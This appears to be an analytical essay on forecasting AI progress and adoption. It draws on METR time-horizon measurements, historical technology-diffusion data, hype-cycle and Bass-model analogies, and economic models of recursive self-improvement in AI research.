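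Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Yet models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, and only about a year to get from there to nearly 5 hours, so AI progress may have sped up even more than METR's chart suggests.

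The longest horizons are much less certain than the trend line suggests. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview's horizon.

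METR has since looked for harder tests. In November it published its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

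Most of METR's evidence also comes from tasks in which a single error rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own description of these tasks as "unpunishing". METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, using less robust data, and found that Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly than AI models did at programming.

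### Is the gap between 50% and 80% closing?

METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The first three rows below use METR's original set of tasks, and the last uses the larger one. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview is from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam reads it from METR's chart.

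| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

The gap between the two horizons has grown from 44 minutes to at least 12 hours, as it would if both grew exponentially at the same rate. Their ratio is a better test because it depends only on how steeply success falls with task length. The ratio nearly tripled during 2025 and may then have dropped back. But the confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon allows any ratio from about 2 to 14, so the last row is too uncertain to show whether it did.

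Measuring the delay between 50% and 80% reliability avoids this problem, because it needs no measurements above 16 hours. Opus 4.5 could do 27-minute tasks at 80% about a year after earlier models could do them at 50%. Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks at 80% only about five months after Opus 4.5 could do slightly longer ones at 50%. These results suggest that the delay is shrinking, but they come from just two models, tested on different sets of tasks. METR calls the 50% and 80% trends "very similar". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus doubts that the chart is very informative about reliability, but he agrees that the two curves have the same shape. For now, it is safer to assume that 80% reliability follows 50% by about six months to a year.

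Data from real work are less encouraging. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about nine times its 80% horizon. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

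A ratio as high as nine suggests that agents don't fail at random. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in each minute of work, the ratio would be 3.1. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Trying again doesn't help with tasks an agent always fails, so engineers have to find and fix those weaknesses separately, much as Waymo has to with unusual events on the road.

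Employers who want to leave an agent unsupervised would need to know its time horizon at 99% reliability or higher. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives about 10 minutes for Mythos Preview and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, an implausibly large difference for models released months apart. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely.

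## How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

Karpathy's estimate of a decade for AI agents is based largely on one earlier technology, the self-driving car. Electricity, streaming and virtual reality are also tempting analogies, because everyone knows roughly how they turned out. But famous cases are a poor sample, because people remember technologies for changing the world or failing expensively. Economists and investors have assembled larger samples, and a few researchers have tested how well forecasting by analogy works.

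### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, PCs and the internet. For each country and technology, they estimated an adoption lag, the number of years between the invention and the country's first real use of it. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version published in 2010, the average is 45.

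Comin and Hobijn inferred each starting date from the shape of the later data. Use of a technology tends to climb steeply soon after it arrives and more gently later, so a curve that is still steep suggests a late arrival. For example, the first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the later growth of the merchant fleet implies that the United States adopted the technology in about 1813, a lag of 25 years. The method often fails, and in 394 of the 1,278 cases with enough data it put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped those cases and some imprecise ones, which left 836.

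The average lag of 45 years covers only the time until a country starts using a technology, which can be decades before half its people use it. The average time to mass adoption would therefore be longer.

The average lag is also a poor guide to any single technology, because the lags have a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, so a forecaster gains much more by comparing with the right kind of technology than with the right kind of country.

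Newer technologies have arrived faster. On average, a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of its results.

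| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars show that a technology with a recent invention date can still have a long lag. The lag for electric cars is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from the 1890s, when Americans could already buy electric cars, would add about eighty years.

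Extending the trend to new inventions is risky. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade from the PC's 14 years, they would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues measure it as a percentage instead, which keeps the predicted lag above zero, and find that lags are about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention. Their equation gives a typical lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, but about a year and a half when fitted only to technologies invented after 1990. The second figure deserves little trust, because that group contains only three generations of mobile network, and the data include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people without a phone.

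The spread of generative AI among students fits the general trend. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of students at Middlebury College, a selective American college, in which 82.5% were using AI for their studies about two years after ChatGPT appeared. The share was under 10% before spring 2023, about 39% that autumn and then over 80%. These figures look like a very steep S-curve, although the paper contrasts them with the usual one. Nearly a quarter of the students used AI only a few times a semester.

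In the data of Fink and colleagues, a technology invented a century later reaches countries with a 67% shorter lag, but countries use it only about 12% more intensively, relative to rich countries. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that how much a technology is used does not follow a logistic curve.

The largest gap in these data is that they omit technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. The lags for these technologies can help predict how long a successful technology will take to arrive, but not whether a technology will succeed.

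### How often a disappointing technology recovers

The best-known general claim about failure and recovery is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew in 1995. In it, a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs slowly to widespread, productive use. Gartner says the cycle takes three to five years in many cases, but that some technologies "fall off along the way". Supporters of a struggling technology like the chart because it makes a setback look like a stage on the way to success.

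Every year Gartner publishes a chart that places dozens of technologies along the curve. The claim is unusually easy to check because the analysts recorded their judgments before anyone knew the result. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on them, over 50 for only a single year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved along the curve more or less as drawn. In a passage quoted by Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, Mullany concludes that the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the successes and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

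The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never come back. If both figures describe the same group, about half of all technologies enter the trough, since four-tenths of a half is a fifth. Many of the others, such as cloud computing and social media, became popular without a slump. (Mullany and The Economist evidently read cloud computing's path differently, which shows how much these counts depend on judgment.)

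A technology in the trough therefore has about a 40% chance of recovering, before a forecaster considers anything specific to it. This estimate is rough because Gartner's vertical axis measures expectations, which nobody can observe directly. The Economist article quotes the management professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the evidence "vibe-based data". The share that recovers also depends on when the counting stops, since someone counting in 2000 would have listed video calling as a failure.

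The article illustrates how little a slump in mood can reveal about adoption. It appeared after AI share prices had fallen by 10% and reported that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. In October 2025 the share was 10% on the same Census question.

### Borrowing a sales curve

Marketers have a more exact way to forecast by analogy. In 1969 Frank Bass, a professor of marketing, published a model in which some people buy a new product independently, for instance after seeing an advertisement, and others buy because people around them have. Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought by year t. The chance that someone who has not yet bought does so over the next year is roughly

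p + q · F(t)

where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. To get the rate of new sales, multiply this by the share of buyers still remaining:

dF/dt = (p + q · F) · (1 − F)

Early on, F is close to zero, so nearly all sales come from p. Later, most sales come from imitation, and they slow when few people are left who haven't bought. If p were zero, this would be the equation for the logistic curve.

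Sales are highest after

ln(q/p) / (p + q) years

*A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) averaged 213 published pairs of values and found a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38. With these values, sales peak after 6.2 years. Lowering p alone to 0.01 delays the peak to 9.3 years.

| Years since launch | Share of eventual buyers, p = 0.03 | Share of eventual buyers, p = 0.01 |
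|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 81% | 55% |

The two products differ only in how many people buy without being influenced by others, yet after five years one has reached a share of its eventual sales two and a half times as large as the other's. Early buyers matter this much because the people who imitate them can only buy after they do.

The formula for when sales peak does not include the size of the market, so doubling the expected number of buyers doubles every year's sales but leaves the peak in the same year. Older products can therefore suggest when a new product's sales will peak even when nobody knows how many people will eventually buy it. They cannot supply that number, and the time to the peak is measured from launch. Anyone using the model for virtual reality in 1970 would have needed a separate forecast of when a headset would go on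 sale. The model also assumes that buyers keep using what they bought, which Quest owners often did not.

Before a product launches, there are no sales from which to estimate p and q, so forecasters borrow the values from earlier products. Bass and colleagues did this in 1992 for DirecTV, an American satellite television service that opened two years later (Bass, Gordon and colleagues, 2001, *DIRECTV*). The earlier products included cable and colour television. To estimate the size of the market, they used a survey of how many people intended to subscribe, and lowered the result because people buy less than they say they will.

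They forecast just under 0.9 million American homes with satellite television after one year and about 9.4 million after five. The actual numbers were about 1.15 million and 10 million, so the forecast was 24% too low after one year and 6% too low after five. Few of the forecasts by Hastings or the VR analysts were nearly as accurate.

DirecTV was an easy case, however. Satellite television offered more channels to people who already owned televisions and had paid for cable for years, so the forecasters could find close analogies and survey respondents knew what they were being asked to buy. The forecasters also took the market size from the survey, and market size is what analogies estimate worst. Bass and his colleagues published after the result was known. A company whose forecast missed by a factor of ten has little reason to describe it in a journal, so published successes are weak evidence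 of how often the method works.

### What happens when researchers test it

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran tested the same approach on more products in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (2013). They fitted the Bass model to the sales of older consumer electronics, then used those values to forecast sales of newer products as if these had not yet been launched. The errors were large. Using several older products was generally safer than relying on one, but the forecasts were still inaccurate. This test is fairer than the DirecTV example because the researchers did not start from a forecast already known to have worked.

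Several analogies help because their errors partly cancel. If each one alone gives a date that is typically wrong by s years, the average of n of them is typically wrong by

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose s is four years. Four analogies with unrelated errors reduce the typical error to two years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four analogies reduce it only to 3.2 years, and no number of further ones could bring it below 2.8. Goldman Sachs's headset forecast had this problem. Adding another successful device to its charts would hardly have improved it, whereas adding the Picturephone might have.

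Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether experts use analogies better when they follow a set procedure. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a takeover battle and a dispute between countries over water, and asked which of several listed decisions the parties had made. Some experts simply gave their judgment. Others had to work through these steps:

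1. List past situations similar to the one described.
2. Rate how similar each one is.
3. Say which of the listed decisions each past situation would point to.

An administrator then turned the answers into a forecast, using the situation the expert had rated most similar.

Experts using only their judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing. With structured analogies they were right 46% of the time. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

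The 14-point gain is the more reliable result. The 60% comes from a self-selected group. People who have lived through a similar dispute and can recall another probably know more about such disputes and might have done better by any method, so the result doesn't show that a second analogy raises accuracy from 46% to 60%. Green and Armstrong also designed the procedure they were testing.

For each conflict, the experts picked one outcome from a short list and did not forecast a date. That task is closer to predicting whether a technology will succeed than when. No comparable experiment shows that structured analogies improve forecasts of technological lags. The procedure still has an advantage for such forecasts, because experts have to list and rate their cases before someone else works out the answer. An expert who already believes in a long delay then has less opportunity to choose electricity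 because it supports that belief.

### Foreseeing what and foreseeing when

Longer-range forecasts come mostly from individuals, and two writers have looked at how such forecasts turned out. Gwern read a 1988 book by the technologist Stewart Brand about MIT's Media Lab some thirty years later and found its predictions "remarkably accurate". Many of the things it described, from broadband to the uses of a smartphone, became part of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. Yet very few of the people in the book became rich from these ideas. They were usually a few years too early or too late, and others made the money.

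Smartphones are his clearest example. The company General Magic was planning a world of small networked touchscreen devices in about 1989, about 18 years before the iPhone. The investor Eric Jackson expected smartphones to take off in the middle of 2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did. In 2014 Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the Mosaic browser, said that the internet ideas of the 1990s were all correct and "just early".

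Gwern's explanation is that people can see that a technology would be useful and is roughly possible long before the last bottleneck disappears, and a small error about that date matters a great deal to a company that can survive for only a few years. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because by the time an idea is clearly ready, someone has already built it. He concludes that society does best when investors keep spreading their bets and occasionally return to old failures, trying each idea roughly in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best one available. This is sensible advice for allocating a research budget, but it gives little help to someone who needs to predict a single date.

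Dan Luu, a software engineer, is much harder on forecasters. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked those whose predictions were old and specific enough to grade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the consultant Patrick Dixon 10%. Admirers credit Kurzweil with 86%, but Luu arrived at 7% by grading the same list of predictions cited for that figure. A gap this wide is a reason to distrust any accuracy score whose grading nobody else has checked.

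Kurzweil's forecast of human lifespans shows how a trend borrowed from another field can mislead. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to lifespans every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, which could not keep speeding up gains in places where people already lived longest. Luu describes the general habit as rounding up the evidence and then assuming that exponential growth in one field will spread to the rest.

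Luu contrasts the futurists with people who did better. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders had an "uncanny" sense of which technologies would matter. Luu attributes these results to deep knowledge of a field and, in general, to learning from past mistakes.

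Gwern finds old predictions strikingly good, and Luu finds them almost all wrong. Much of the difference comes from what they count. Gwern gives credit for things that eventually happened, while Luu grades predictions as stated, including any deadline. Luu could not score the Microsoft group's predictions because their dates were too vague. This supports Gwern's claim that even well-informed people foresee what will happen much better than when.

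Both Gwern and Luu rely on remembered cases, though. People are more likely to reread an old book about a 1980s laboratory if the laboratory's vision came true. Gwern blames survivorship bias, noticing only what lasted, for making successful start-ups look inevitable, but it may also have shaped his choice of the Media Lab. Luu did not choose the futurists, but he admits that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory and that this could bias the comparison. The gap between Yegge's 50% and Kurzweil's 7% therefore doesn't measure how much expertise improves forecasts.

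Gwern's thesis also has a logical weakness. A prediction without a deadline can never be proven wrong, because it may still come true later. Forecasters would therefore seem somewhat better at predicting what will happen than when, even if they were equally bad at both. His thesis is most convincing where someone gave a date for a technology that later arrived, as Hastings did for streaming, because the same person can then be right about the technology but wrong about the date.

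### A procedure the evidence supports

Nothing in this record justifies taking a single date from a single precedent. It does support a slower way of using analogies:

1. Fix the two events first, such as the first usable product and use by half of workers, and apply them to every case.
2. List at least five or six cases before looking up their lags. Include failures, and rate how closely each one resembles the new technology in what holds it back.
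3. Estimate the chance that the technology gets there at all, then the lag if it does.
4. Report the spread of the lags along with the middle one.
5. Write the forecast down with a deadline, so that someone else can score it.

Suppose a forecaster finds six reasonable analogies for a new product. Two never reached half of households, and the other four took 5, 9, 14 and 30 years. These cases suggest the product has about a two in three chance of reaching half of households, with a median time of 11.5 years if it does. Three of the six got there within 15 years, so the product's chance of doing the same is about 50%. Leaving out the two failures would raise that estimate to 75%. Six cases are too few for precise odds, and the forecaster should adjust these figures if some cases are much closer matches than others.

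Forecasters should also rely less on the analogies once the product has sales of its own. In the Bass example, the product with the higher p had reached 3.6% of its eventual buyers after a year, and the other had reached 1.2%. If a survey has reasonably estimated the market's size, a forecaster can then tell which older products the new one is following and drop the rest. Without such a survey, a forecaster can't tell from first-year sales whether the product is starting slowly or has a small market.

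## Where AI fits the earlier cases and where it does not

The table applies the start of that procedure to six cases. Except for railways and fibre, the years run from the first usable product.

| Case | What was missing | Who had to change | Years to mass adoption | Years to an economic effect | Early investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (1885) | New factory layouts, tools built for motors, cheap utility power | Factory owners and toolmakers | About 33, to half of factory power | About 35 | Mixed; Westinghouse, a leading manufacturer, went into receivership in 1907 but survived |
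| PCs and the web (1977 or 1981) | Skills and redesigned office work | Firms and their staff | 12–16, to about 45% of workers | 14–18 | Some grew rich; the Nasdaq index fell 78% after March 2000 |
| Streaming video (2007) | Home broadband, film licences, connected televisions | Network companies and studios | 5, to most of Netflix's revenue; over 18, to half of viewing | None identified | Time Warner lost its Orlando money; Netflix's shareholders gained |
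| Railways and fibre | Enough traffic to pay for the networks | Passengers, shippers, home internet suppliers | 7–12 from the telecoms crash to large-scale streaming | Not dated | Heavy losses in the 1840s and 2000s, gains in the 1830s |
| Virtual reality (2019) | A reason to wear a headset every day | Buyers | Not reached after 7 | None | Meta's VR and AR division had lost about $101 billion by September 2026 |
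| Self-driving cars (2020) | Reliability in rare situations | Developers and regulators, city by city | Not reached after 6 | None | General Motors gave up after more than $10 billion; Waymo is still expanding |

Generative AI reached about 45% of American workers within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. Among the earlier technologies, only streaming comes close to that pace, if measured by Netflix's revenue.

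Only two of the cases have an economic effect with a known date, and in both it came soon after the technology reached about half its market. Electric motors supplied 53% of factory power in 1919, just before productivity surged. Computers reached 46% of workers in 1993, and productivity surged two years later. The motor figure is a share of horsepower, though, and the closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours. That share is only 5 to 6%, so the comparison with motors gives little reason to expect AI's effect soon.

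The technologies that spread quickly required little from customers. Netflix's subscribers didn't have to rearrange their homes, and other companies built broadband for their own reasons. A factory owner, however, had to pay for a new building to get most of the benefit of an electric motor. Self-driving taxis require even less from customers than Netflix does, yet they have spread slowly because their mistakes can kill people, while a film that freezes wastes only a few seconds.

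Qadri and colleagues distinguish between consequences that follow from how a technology works and those that depend on people's choices. They are writing about culture, but the distinction is useful for lags too. Any owner who put a motor on each machine had to find a new layout to get the full gain. But expensive electricity was a problem a government could solve, and Britain built most of a national grid in four years.

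### Chatbots, coding, agents and robots

AI's main uses differ in how much they require of customers and in how serious their mistakes are, so a forecaster should not expect them all to follow the same adoption curve.

Chatbots are closest to streaming after broadband arrived. They run on devices people already own, and users can ignore a bad answer if they notice it. Improvements also reach many users at once, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, subscribers to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use them the same day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

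The use of AI for coding has spread even faster in the companies that make AI. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Programmers can adopt AI unusually easily because they already work on computers, can test code automatically and can undo most mistakes.

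More code does not mean equally more software, however. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A standard formula shows how a large gain in one step becomes a small one overall:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times as fast that part becomes. An increase of 180% makes k 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work of producing a release, the whole process would be 1.3 times as fast, matching the 30%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Another possible explanation is that developers are making smaller changes more often, which would raise activity without getting anything finished sooner. And if nobody downloads the additional releases, even the 30% overstates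 the benefit.

Agents that do whole jobs inside firms combine the problems of the electric motor and the self-driving car, because the firm has to reorganise and also trust the agent with unusual cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That is under half a percentage point of productivity a year, compared with the increase of about 1.5 points after 1995. The forecasts also imply that firms will need slightly less labour. Executives may be as bad at predicting AI as anyone else, but they decide how fast their firms reorganise.

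Robots are the slowest of the four on this reasoning. A company can copy software to a million customers overnight, but it has to build, deliver and maintain every robot, and a clumsy one can injure someone. The first industrial robot started work at a General Motors plant in 1961. More than sixty years later, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation worldwide, most of them repeating programmed movements in workplaces designed around them. Better AI could let robots work in ordinary surroundings, but there they would meet the kind of rare events that have limited self-driving cars to a few cities.

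### The argument that no earlier curve applies

Unlike electric motors and virtual reality headsets, AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can connect a firm's software, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. If much of the delay in electrifying factories came from working out how to use motors, the delay for AI might be far shorter, because AI can help firms work out how to use it.

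There is little evidence yet that this is happening on a large scale. The executives' answers suggest that it was not when they were surveyed, and OpenAI still sends human engineers to help important customers.

The larger claim is that AI will speed up AI research, so that each generation of models arrives sooner or improves more than the last. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a strong version of this claim. It predicts that within a year or two each leading developer's "workforce" will grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems whose only objective is to make themselves smarter.

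Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and in 2025 and 2026 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

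People call this recursive self-improvement, but two of the economists say in a note for METR (2026) that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous progress or for growth that keeps accelerating. It has already begun under the loosest definition, but showing that it meets the stricter ones would take much more evidence.

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Leading 26% of the research is also compatible with a modest speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the formula gives an overall speed-up of

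1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, on a test it chose, it had reached a goal it had set itself: an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

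Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in its safety framework, Infobae reports. The 2025 version of that framework defines "High" as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. This would be a large benefit, but the assistant would still be working for a human researcher.

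Outside tests have been less impressive. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further one per cent took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, although it called the figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The models made only small contributions, while the same money would have bought roughly four percentage points of improvement from people.

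*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a way to interpret this result by comparing an agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. It notes that several prominent researchers think AI is taking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent will look productive on code that nobody has optimised and poor on code that experts have spent months improving. Its early successes would then overstate how much it can speed up the harder research that remains. Newer models may be able to make harder improvements, so the result needs rechecking with each generation.

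### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback as a loop in which a more capable AI model makes researchers more productive, the researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the next AI model more capable. The economists measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing if each additional index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

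The threshold follows from how much the index responds to better algorithms. Epoch's data suggest that it rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency, as the 15% figure implies, then

points returned per point gained = 6.5 × increase in research productivity per point

At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to another 0.59 points, which lead to 0.34 more, and so on in shrinking rounds. The table shows the sum of these rounds.

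| Increase in research productivity per index point | Points returned per point gained | Total from an initial gain of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 15.4% or more | 1 or more | No limit while the rate holds |

The current estimate therefore already allows for substantial feedback. Other things being equal, a point gained by building a larger data centre would eventually be worth 2.4 points. The total also rises quickly near the threshold, so a forecaster cannot assume that 9% is safely short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues say the rate has been increasing.

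The 9% is also very uncertain because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. The economists cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Over the same number of index points, a fourfold gain implies a return per point about four times as high as a 1.4-fold gain does, which is a wider range than the gap between 9% and 15%. In METR's note, the two economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

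Several things could weaken the loop as AI improves:

- **Human judgment.** If agents can run experiments but not choose good ones, people will limit the pace.
- **Computing for experiments.** In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A developer with a hundred times as many automated researchers and only three times as many chips would leave most of them waiting.
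- **Data.** Better algorithms may not help much if developers run out of good material to train on.
- **Training budgets.** The four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computing may not last.

Training budgets matter more than the debate about automated researchers suggests. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700. By the relation above, that adds about 6 points a year to the index. If an increase in computing raises the index as much as an equal increase in efficiency, as the economists assume, 4.5-fold annual growth in training computing adds about 10. If training runs stopped growing, automated researchers would have to make algorithms improve well over twice as fast to compensate.

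How quickly AI progress feeds back into research matters as well as how strongly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the outcome depends on how much a better AI helps research, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long each gain takes to speed up research. Suppose each point gained in one round led to 1.1 points in the next, which is enough for self-sustaining growth. The points gained per round would grow by 46% in two years if a round took six months, and would roughly triple if it took two months. Self-sustaining growth can therefore be slow enough at first to look like the ordinary trend.

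Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that improves rapidly at the skills used in AI research and only slowly at everything else. Capability forecasts based on coding tests would then be right, even though the rest of the economy changed little.

### Limits outside the technology

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, sees AI self-improvement as a central point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor and was surprised that they barely discussed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they left it out because it would not change their conclusion that AI's effects will be gradual. Rewriting its own code does not let an AI change who is liable when a patient is harmed, shorten a safety trial or persuade two departments to merge their records. They add that many of these limits should exist because they let people control the results.

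This is a good argument against expecting self-improving AI to transform hospitals in a year. It works less well where AI companies use their own products. OpenAI did not need a hospital's approval to give its researchers agents, and much of the acceleration argument concerns what happens inside such companies. New firms with few established procedures can also avoid some of the barriers, though not liability or safety law.

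Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement and might be unusually bad at finding new approaches. This argument looks weaker after a year in which developers gave agents a growing share of their research, though no developer has shown that it can do research without people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about deployment doesn't depend on it. They acknowledge that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

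### Fitting a ceiling to AI's capabilities

Another objection to acceleration is that progress has already begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest part was already in the past. They also proposed that the trend combines two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added later. In that model, progress looks exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly as gains from the underlying models were fading. They offer this as a competing hypothesis to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and do not make a forecast of their own.

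They are right that a few years of data can fit very different curves. This also weakens their own fit, because curves fitted to so little data tend to put the turning point too early.

The best models at the start of 2026 had time horizons of about five to seven hours. If horizons were following a plain logistic curve already past its midpoint, they would level off at less than twice that, below 14 hours. A few months later, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is evidence against such a curve but doesn't refute it, because the measurement's 95% confidence interval starts at 8.5 hours.

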